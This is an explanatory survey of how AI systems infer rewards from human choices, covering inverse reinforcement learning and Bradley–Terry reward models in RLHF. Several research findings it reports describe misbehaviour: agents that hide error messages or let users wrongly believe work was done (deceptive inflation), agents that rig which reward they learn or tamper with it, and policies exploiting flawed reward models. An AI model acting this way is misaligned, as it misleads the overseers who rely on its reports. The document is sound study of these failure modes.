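Ramachandran and Amir (2007) showed how to combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability for each possible reward. Suppose a robot watches someone walk to a door by one of two equally long routes, one over grass and one on pavement. It considers two rewards equally likely at the start. Either the grass is fine and both routes are worth 0, or the grass is off limits and crossing it is worth −2. With β = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

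| Possible reward | Person takes pavement | Person crosses grass |
|---|---|---|
| Grass is fine | 50% | 50% |
| Grass is off limits | 88% | 12% |

If the person takes the pavement, the probability that the grass is off limits rises from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50), or about 64%. After five trips on the pavement, it is 94%. A single walk across the grass then lowers it only to 80%, because the model allows for occasional mistakes. With a very large β, the robot would treat that one walk as proof that the grass is fine.

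The robot has to know β for this to work, because the probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. A person with β = 2 who minds the grass by 1 point would make the same choices as a person with β = 1 who minds it by 2.

### When the person knows the robot is learning

People may act differently when they want a robot to learn from them than when they are just walking to a door. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models teaching and learning as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person can see the parameters of the reward function. Because the payoff is shared, both gain when the person acts in ways that help the robot learn those parameters.

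Solving this game took a lot of computation at first. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be fully rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the best strategy was for the person to teach and for the robot to interpret the person's actions as teaching.

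In the grass example, a teacher who doesn't mind the grass will always walk over it, since taking the pavement would leave the robot unsure. A robot that expects to be taught will therefore treat a single trip on the pavement as proof that the grass is off limits. If the person doesn't mind the grass and was only walking to the door, not teaching, the robot has a 50% chance of becoming wrongly certain that the grass is off limits.

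This example comes from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), which proved that in any game with a shared payoff, it is safer for a robot to assume people are not teaching. A robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary walker draws conclusions that are too weak. The opposite mistake leads to conclusions that are too strong, which never gives a better result than the first mistake and often gives a worse one.

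Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on data from 60 crowdworkers, who moved through grids of coloured tiles that could be safe or dangerous. Some of the workers knew that a learner would see their route. Even with these workers, the robot that assumed no teaching inferred the correct reward slightly more often than the one that assumed teaching, although the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person did not help. A model that predicts people's actions better can still be worse for inferring what they want.

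### From demonstrations to praise

Jeon and colleagues extended the noisily rational model to almost any human reaction by treating the reaction as a choice. The robot needs to know which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for. When a person is asked which of two behaviours is better, the options are those two behaviours, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model that developers use to fit scores to comparisons.

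Switching off a robot is a less obvious example of a choice that reveals a preference. Someone who switches it off as it reaches for a vase chooses to have it stay still from then on instead of letting it do whatever it was about to do. The robot can infer that the person preferred this, and it can use that information the next time it sees a vase.

A written reward function is also a choice, an idea called inverse reward design. The programmer picks a proxy because it leads to good behaviour in the settings they have in mind, so

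P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces there)

Suppose a programmer writes a cleaning robot's reward function with only tiled floors in mind and leaves out carpets. On tiles, this proxy reward produces the same behaviour whether or not the programmer would mind a wet carpet. The robot therefore has no evidence about carpets and should be cautious when it first encounters one.

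For praise, the options are to reward or to punish. Jeon and colleagues let praise stand for what the robot did and punishment stand for what the person had expected it to do:

P(praise) = exp(β × r(actual)) / [exp(β × r(actual)) + exp(β × r(expected))]

If the dog's bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 5 and 10, and β = 0.2, a trainer praises the alright route 73% of the time when expecting the bad one, but only 27% when expecting the good one. This fits the finding of MacGlashan and colleagues that people judge a dog against its past performance.

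The method depends on correctly identifying the options a person chose from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may guess them wrongly because it never sees them. If a chatbot user presses thumbs-up to close a pop-up window, the choice was between closing the window and leaving it open, so the press is weak evidence about the quality of the answer.

The method can also fail when the options are right. In the household budget example, if users expected the same of both answers, the approval rates of 70% and 60% would, with β = 1, make the inferred reward for the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.44. The model treats every error as random, so it counts a consistent error as a preference.

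### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could instead learn people's errors along with their goals. In their model, a planner turns a person's reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and tries to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward.

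Suppose a user always approves of agreeable answers, right or wrong. The user might

- want agreement and choose perfectly,
- want correct answers but be unable to resist flattery,
- hate agreement and always choose what they like least, or
- want nothing and press the button out of habit.

All of these predict the same button presses in every conversation, so more conversations will not help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour if we choose the planner to match. This is worse than the problem with the cat, where an observer could learn more by changing the layout of the house. Without an assumption about the planner, any policy the agent follows has, under some possible reward, a loss at least half as large as the worst loss any policy could incur.

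When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Any such pair has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one that just describes the behaviour. A program that explains the behaviour as habit, or as the person wanting to do exactly what they do, needs only a few more lines than that description.

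Simplicity favours the empty explanations, because a realistic one has to specify people's biases and so needs much more detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to give the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine.

Favouring simpler explanations also cannot rule out a reward that is the opposite of the true one. Adding a minus sign to both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and barely lengthens the program. In the noisily rational formula, for example, a person with β = 1 who dislikes the grass by 2 points makes the same choices as one with β = −1 who likes it by 2 points.

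Armstrong and Mindermann's results hold only for programming languages that can express simple operations briefly, because the length of a program depends on the language. They support their claim that realistic explanations are longer with evidence about human biases, but they do not prove it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also reply to their own result, noting that people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let an agent infer the rest from data. For example, assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones is enough to rule out the reversed reward.

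That assumption is reasonable for someone choosing a route to a door, but it fails for the household budget, where the worse answer gets more approval. An agent could still recover the truth there if it knew specifically that the users had not noticed the arithmetic mistake.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied evaluators who are noisily rational but judge by what they believe happened. If these evaluators see everything, their comparisons contain enough information to determine the best policy, but if they see only part of what happened, they may reward an agent for appearing to perform well.

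In one example, an agent has installed the programming language Python on a user's computer and can now try to install an add-on called NumPy. The user sees only a log, which by default records failures but not successes, so an empty log could mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried. The agent can also turn on detailed logging, which records successes too but annoys the user.

Let a working NumPy be worth 5, a failed attempt −1 and the nuisance of a detailed log after a success −1, and suppose that attempts succeed 80% of the time. The apparent value of each plan depends on how likely the user thinks it is that an empty log means success:

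| Plan | True value | Apparent value, trusting user (90%) | Apparent value, doubtful user (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Install with the default log | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Install with a detailed log | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The default installation is best, but neither user's feedback would teach the agent to choose it. With a trusting user, the agent learns to do nothing and let the user assume that NumPy is installed. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the evaluator overestimates the agent more than under a reference policy and the agent looks at least as good as under that policy. With a doubtful user, the agent learns to produce a detailed log that the user would rather not have. They call this overjustification, in which the evaluator underestimates the agent less than under the reference policy but the true value is lower.

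They proved that in their model, when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but is not the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best policy.

In another example the agent can hide error messages. A visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden one −6. An agent trained on the user's feedback will hide its errors unless the user, on seeing a log with no error, is more than 5/6 sure that the agent has hidden one. Few people are that suspicious of an uneventful log. (Whether training misleads real evaluators is a matter for experiments, which came later.)

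If the agent knows what the user believes, it can sometimes undo the error. In the NumPy example, a trusting user's choices show that an empty log seems worth 4.5 to them. Comparisons involving logs with only one possible meaning show that doing nothing is worth 0. The agent can then solve 0.9 × (value of NumPy) + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 and find that NumPy is worth 5.

The error-hiding example does not allow this. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the user's choices reveal only an average of the values of success with and without suppression, weighted by how likely the user thinks each is. Suppose the user thinks there is a 10% chance that messages were suppressed. The agent could overvalue success with suppressed messages by 90 points, undervalue ordinary success by 10, and still predict every choice correctly, because the two errors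 cancel (0.1 × 90 = 0.9 × 10). It would then have a strong reason to suppress messages.

In general, modelling beliefs removes the ambiguity when every change to the rewards that alters how much better one sequence of events is than another also alters the expected value of something the evaluator sees. Lang and colleagues showed that in such cases a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. They leave open how a developer would find out what evaluators believe. In the budget example, the developer would need to know how likely users think it is that a cheerful answer hides a mistake.

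### Acting without knowing the reward

An agent may have to act while several rewards still fit the evidence. Most existing methods arbitrarily pick one and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit.

Suppose the feedback does not show whether a user wants short reports or detailed ones. The preferred kind is worth 1, the other kind is worth 0, and a medium-length report is worth 0.6 either way. A short or detailed report could lose 1 point compared with the best choice, while a medium report can lose only 0.4, so the agent writes the medium one.

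Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining loss, 0.4 here, the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. A developer can use it to decide whether to collect more feedback before using the agent. The same feedback can be informative enough for one task but not another. If the agent only had to choose between a medium report and a blank page worth 0, it would lose nothing by not knowing which length the user prefers.

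The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among the candidates. In the budget example, a developer who assumes that users approve more of better answers will exclude the true reward and then calculate the worst case over the wrong set. If the developer makes no assumption about users, the set contains every reward, including the reverse of the true one, and even the most cautious action may be very bad.

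### People who are still learning what they like

All the models so far assume that people already know what they want. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding that they prefer thrillers, so their early choices are poor evidence of their tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. The person finds out how good each choice was, but the observer sees only the choices.

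They first assumed only that the person improves, so that the average loss from choosing worse options shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, an observer can then do nearly as well as the person by predicting that the person's last choice was the best one. If the person loses a total of 60 points over 1,000 films by choosing worse genres, an observer who always recommends the last genre chosen loses at most 61.

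The observer still cannot tell how much the person likes each genre. A viewer who likes comedies almost as much as thrillers and one who can't stand comedies may both end up watching only thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can reliably tell such people apart, however long the observer watches them.

They then assumed that the person becomes noisily rational, with reward estimates that approach the true values. This person keeps choosing comedies occasionally, and how often they do so shows how much they like comedies. An observer who knows β and the sum of all the rewards can recover each reward from how often the person has chosen each option.

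Both results depend on the person finding out how good their choices were. A film viewer usually knows within two hours, but a user who gives a faulty budget a thumbs-up may not find out until much later, when the rent is due.

### Reactions whose meaning is unknown

In interaction-grounded learning, an agent tries to learn both what ambiguous reactions, such as emoji, mean and which actions lead to good ones, without ever observing the reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, trace the approach to Xie and colleagues (2021), who assumed that the feedback is conditionally independent of the action and the context given the latent reward. This means that, for a given reward, the reaction does not depend on what the agent did or whom it did it for.

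This is unrealistic when different people express themselves differently. Zhang and colleagues let the reaction depend on the context, which includes the user, but still not on the action. They also assume that the user's reaction reveals whether the reward was 0 or 1, if it is read correctly.

Suppose a service has ten stories, and a user likes exactly one of them. The service shows a story at random and tries to guess from the user's reaction which story it showed. If the user shows pleasure, the service can eventually learn to name the story with certainty. If the user shows displeasure, the story could be any of the other nine, each with probability 1/9. The service can therefore infer that the reaction that identifies the story is the sign of pleasure.

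The method must assume that good outcomes are rare. If the user liked nine stories and disliked one, it would mistake displeasure for pleasure. Zhang and colleagues require that the expected rewards of the available actions add up to less than half the number of actions, and that at least one action be good enough to stand out. Without some such condition, the inferred reward could be the reverse of the true one, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

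The agent also learns more slowly. It must spend time acting at random, and Zhang and colleagues can guarantee only that its loss after T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3). Methods that observe the reward can often achieve √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bounds are 10,000 and 1,000 respectively.

Rare bad reactions can also be mistaken for good ones. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of a dog that shakes with fear at a neighbour's lawnmower. A method that recognises only two states, happy and unhappy, would classify the rare shaking as happiness and try to cause more of it. The researchers added a third state for strong dislike and some examples whose meaning they already knew. Their method matched Microsoft's existing image recommendation system on desirable feedback and drew fewer negative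 reactions. On data from Facebook news pages, where different groups of readers use emoji differently, its recommendations were consistently good across the groups.

The budget example violates the central assumption because the reaction depends on the action even when the reward is known. Users are more likely to approve of a wrong answer that sounds agreeable than an equally wrong one that sounds gloomy. The good outcome also isn't rare enough, since one of the two answers is good.

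### When the agent can choose its evidence

An agent that learns its reward while acting can influence the evidence it learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother.

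Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change which reward function it should expect to learn. They call it uninfluenceable if the learned reward depends only on facts about the world. For example, if a child's parents always agree, the child can learn their answer to a question by asking either of them but cannot change it.

They built the example as a small grid with money on one side of the agent and a stethoscope on the other. The father was one square away and the mother two, and each step cost 0.1. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. They compared an ordinary agent, which adopted the first answer it heard, with one that pursued whatever the mother would have said if asked:

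| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Reward it counted | Correct reward | Correct reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

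In the first case, the ordinary agent already knew what the mother would say, but it walked over to ask her because only a spoken answer counted. In the second, it avoided asking a question whose answer would have made its task less rewarding. While it remained undecided, it could count half of the banker's reward.

The third case is not riggable, because either parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" and the agent can't change those odds. The agent still did badly by choosing the more convenient parent. Armstrong and colleagues give a more extreme example in which an agent aims to win at chess and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent may change its aim to losing. The chance that it will aim for white to win is 50% either way, but the agent chooses to aim for a loss because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

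A riggable process can also make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever the career. The child still asks her, because the remaining 9 points are more than the 1 point available to a doctor. Judged by the reward for either career, the child would have done better to ask the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process can produce this kind of loss if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

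Their remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write its own reward. If it is told to maximize the reward that the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process that people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so developers who use this remedy must settle a great deal in advance. Even for the simple example, they would have to define what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The remedy also does not ensure that the answer is right. If the mother is mistaken about what would suit her child, the agent will pursue the money directly.

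## Reward models learned from comparisons, 2017–2026

In TAMER and COACH, trainers praise an agent as it acts, so they have to watch it the whole time. That is practical for a short session of Tetris, but an agent that learns from screen images can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore asked people to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. They trained a reward model to predict those judgments and used it to supply the reward for everything else.

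They also had people watch two short clips of the agent and pick the better one instead of scoring each clip, because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found the same with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their evaluators struggled to make fine distinctions with numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on artificial tasks.

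Comparisons can help even when exact scores are available. On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues got much better results from a reward model that predicted comparisons than from one that predicted the true scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On Atari games neither had a consistent advantage.

A single comparison shows which clip someone prefers but not by how much. Developers infer the strength of the preference from how often people's choices differ.

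### How choices become scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, starts by giving each item a positive strength. An item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. If we write each strength as eʳ, where the score r can be any number, the chance that B beats A is

P = e^(r_B) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

The odds P/(1 − P) are then e^(r_B − r_A), so

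r_B − r_A = ln(P/(1 − P))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

To fit the scores to data, a developer looks for the ones that make the observed choices most likely. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

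loss = −sum of ln P(chosen item beats rejected item)

If evaluators pick B over A in 60 of 100 comparisons, the loss is −60 ln P − 40 ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that they pick B. The loss is smallest when 60/P = 40/(1 − P), which gives P = 0.6. B's score is then higher than A's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If they pick B 90 times, the gap is about 2.2. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap.

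If all 100 evaluators pick B, the loss is −100 ln P, where P is the predicted probability that an evaluator picks B. Widening the score gap in B's favor always raises P and lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it. The strength of a preference therefore can't be measured from choices that never vary. Developers usually add a penalty for large scores, which keeps the gap finite, but the size of the gap then depends on the penalty as well as on the evaluators.

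In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a simulated evaluator that always picked the clip with more points. Its labels lost the size of the difference, so a choice between 10 and 11 points produced the same label as a choice between 10 and 100.

### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time:

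1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person, who chooses one, calls it a tie or says that the two can't be compared.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

A clip's score is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for each moment in it, so choices between clips can train the model to predict rewards for individual moments.

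Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. With this assumption, one stray click on a pair with a score gap of 10 adds only about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so it is less likely to distort the scores. The assumption also changes the gap inferred from a lopsided result. If 95 of 100 people pick B, the plain formula gives a gap of 2.9. With the assumption, random answers account for all five votes against B, and the gap is again unbounded.

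The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a short description of each task and usually made each comparison in three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots learned nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Human comparisons were usually only slightly less effective than error-free comparisons generated by a program.

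The Atari results, from 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. The agent improved substantially on most games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, where short clips can be hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro it did better than a similar agent trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. Labelling one game took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

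The method also worked on tasks that had no reward function. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do consecutive backflips. The evidence is limited in places, because each result with human feedback on the standard tasks came from a single run, and the researchers themselves judged the backflips.

The timing of human feedback mattered. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned in Pong to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model, trained only on early clips, had learned only part of what counts in the game. If people keep comparing new clips throughout training, they can spot such behaviour as it appears and rate it lower.

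### Testing a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games using an expert player's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons. They then froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited flaws in the reward models, and their predicted reward rose dramatically while their actual game score collapsed.

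With continuing feedback, the researchers saw temporary drops in score but no lasting exploitation. Most of these runs used the simulated evaluator, which could always tell that a loophole earned no points. A person who is taken in by a loophole will not mark it down, however often they see it. (Later researchers measured how far a policy can safely train against a finished reward model.)

Because their human annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons, the researchers also made the simulated evaluator err at random at various rates. Errors at the human rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and few comparisons are informative.

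Random mistakes explained only part of the gap between human and simulated feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge the annotators marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, which was a systematic bias relative to the game's score. The agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

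### From video clips to language models

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Labelers chose the best of four texts, and the extended formula set each text's chance of being chosen to its eʳ divided by the sum of eʳ over all four. The researchers also subtracted from the reward a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities had moved from the original's.

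About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach the model to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. With 60,000 comparisons of summaries, the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Labelers liked these summaries, perhaps because some labelers used copying as a quick check of accuracy. As with Pong, continuing to collect feedback during training helped. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the model trained this way 71% of the time over one trained only on comparisons of the original model's texts.

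In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked more closely with their labelers, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to many kinds of requests and produced InstructGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

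Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes updating a chatbot's reward model and policy about once a week with new comparisons. Crowdworkers could say how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences. They weighted the rest equally, so the reward model could learn the strength of a preference only from disagreement among the comparisons.

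These projects also measured how often people agreed. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports agreement rates for one overall question and for separate questions about helpfulness and safety.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues (best of four) | Researchers with each other | about 60% |
| | Researchers with labelers, on sentiment | 38% |
| | Researchers with labelers, on summaries | 46% |
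| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| | Researchers with labelers | 77% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers with each other | 72.6% |
| | Labelers who supplied no training data | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
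| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall question | 61.65% |
| | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.00% |
| | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.53% |

Random guessing would give 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. Even high agreement would not show that people are right. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, although the company had told them to reward honesty. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite evidence that preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings.

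The *Safe RLHF* figures suggest that people disagree partly because they weigh helpfulness and safety differently. A reward model trained only on their overall choices cannot detect this.

### One score for people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the evaluator is or which instructions they followed.

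One of their examples is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, or use the space for something else. Suppose that 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. On average, mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the Bradley–Terry model gives mentioning it a lower reward, by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

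The comparisons would be the same whether the grant were worth 1,000 points to the low-income students or only 2. The model fits the split in the comparisons as if everyone had the same mild preference and sometimes chose at random.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the learned scores rank items by their Borda count. This is an item's average chance of beating the others, and it corresponds to a well-known voting rule. It can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose a tutoring chatbot can give an explanation, a hint or a bare answer:

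| | Explanation | Hint | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of users | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of users | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average chance of beating the other two | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The explanation has by far the highest average value, and 60% of users prefer it to each alternative. The hint still gets the highest score because it beats the bare answer every time. The fitted model predicts that about 58% of users prefer the hint to the explanation, but only 40% do.

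Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that deterministically learns scores from comparisons alone can always rank items by their average value. Comparisons do give the right order if the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every item, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Independent, identically distributed variation is plausible for momentary lapses of attention but not for the value of a grant.

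The average is also a debatable target. It protects a minority with a great deal at stake but gives extra weight to anyone with extreme preferences, and the researchers warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. Under the Borda count, evaluators may also gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

Their own method gives each answer a mean score μ and a spread σ, and predicts that A beats B with probability

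Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents differences between contexts, so it need not shrink as data accumulates.

The researchers tested the new method on Anthropic's data, in which people had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model's training data did not include which criterion applied to each pair. They then compared how models scored pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of cases. One version of the new method gives each reply probabilities for a fixed set of scores. It ranked the harmful reply higher in 32.1% of cases when it used the average score, and in 13.4% when it used a pessimistic estimate near the bottom of each distribution. With the pessimistic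 estimate, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

The improvement therefore came from being cautious about disputed answers. The experiment tested only how reward models score replies, and a chatbot trained on those scores might behave differently.

### Correcting for noisy labels

If errors are random and their rate is known, a developer can correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains one such correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If each label flips with probability ε, the corrected loss is

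[(1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose people prefer B 90% of the time but 20% of the labels are flipped. B then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the correction recovers (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%. At a flip rate of 50%, the denominator is zero because the labels carry no information about people's preferences. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers at a rate equivalent to flipping 5% of the labels.

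The correction depends heavily on the assumed rate of flipped labels. If the developer assumes that 30% are flipped, the same 74% is corrected to 110%, which is impossible. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that methods built on estimated error rates can be brittle in reward modelling, where those rates are mathematically difficult to identify.

A developer with plenty of data may not need a correction. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved for a simplified setting that the best achievable gain in latent reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided that the policy may move far enough from its starting point. Bradley–Terry noise can reduce the gain by a constant factor but does not change this growth rate. They found the same pattern, with and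 without noise, in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a large reward model instead of people.

Because growth is this slow, extra comparisons soon add little. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm by only 9%.

### When the choice formula is wrong

The theory of Aouad and colleagues assumes that noisy choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, showed that when choices do not follow it, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, and more data only makes that approximation more precise. They simulated both situations and measured the average error in the predicted choice probabilities, in percentage points:

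| Comparisons | Choices follow the model | Choices do not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The model is exact if the winning and losing answers to a given question are drawn independently, for example from one program that writes good answers and another that writes bad ones. It may not fit if a developer makes the better answer by editing the worse one.

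A reward model's accuracy also depends on which comparisons a developer collects. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on general-purpose questions. Models trained on the two datasets that emphasise safety were right 74% and 75% of the time, compared with 82% for a model trained on the same kind of data as the test.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the Bradley–Terry idea that choices depend on the difference between two rewards, but drops the formula that converts this difference into a probability of choice. His methods learn a policy without assuming another formula in its place, so developers don't have to guess, for example, how often people click at random. He proved that the learned policy approaches the best policy allowed under a limit on how far it may move from its starting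 point, and he tested the approach in simulations and on a language model.

The guarantees hold only if the system can represent the best policy and the comparisons are varied enough, which generally means at least three possible answers to a question. Reward must also relate to choice in the same way for every pair of answers.

The tutoring chatbot comparisons break this last condition. The explanation beats the hint 60% of the time, and the hint beats the bare answer every time. If each result depended only on the difference between two rewards, the explanation would also beat the bare answer every time, but it does so only 60% of the time. Learning the formula from the data can therefore correct a wrong assumption about how people make errors, but it cannot make one reward fit two groups that want different things.

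### Asking people for more than a choice

Developers can also collect more informative labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded judgments, such as "slightly better" and "much better", instead of treating all preferences as equal. This greatly reduced how often the model confidently scored the wrong answer higher. Such errors matter because training may push a policy toward answers that receive large false rewards.

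*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds absolute labels to a reward model that learns a mean and a spread for each answer. Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of such a model, since doubling every mean and spread leaves its predictions unchanged. In the paper's simulations, each answer also gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether its value exceeds a lower threshold and one for whether it exceeds a higher threshold. If an answer is labeled above 0 in 84% of cases and above 1 in 50%, its mean must be 1 and its spread about 1.

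For the Pell Grant, a question such as "Would this affect whether you can afford college?" could show how much the minority has at stake. But people make absolute judgments less consistently than comparisons, which was one reason for using comparisons.

A developer still has to decide which disagreements are errors. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that attributes disagreement to ambiguous questions and differing values as well as mistakes, and evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. A correction that treats every minority answer as a flipped label would worsen that under-representation.

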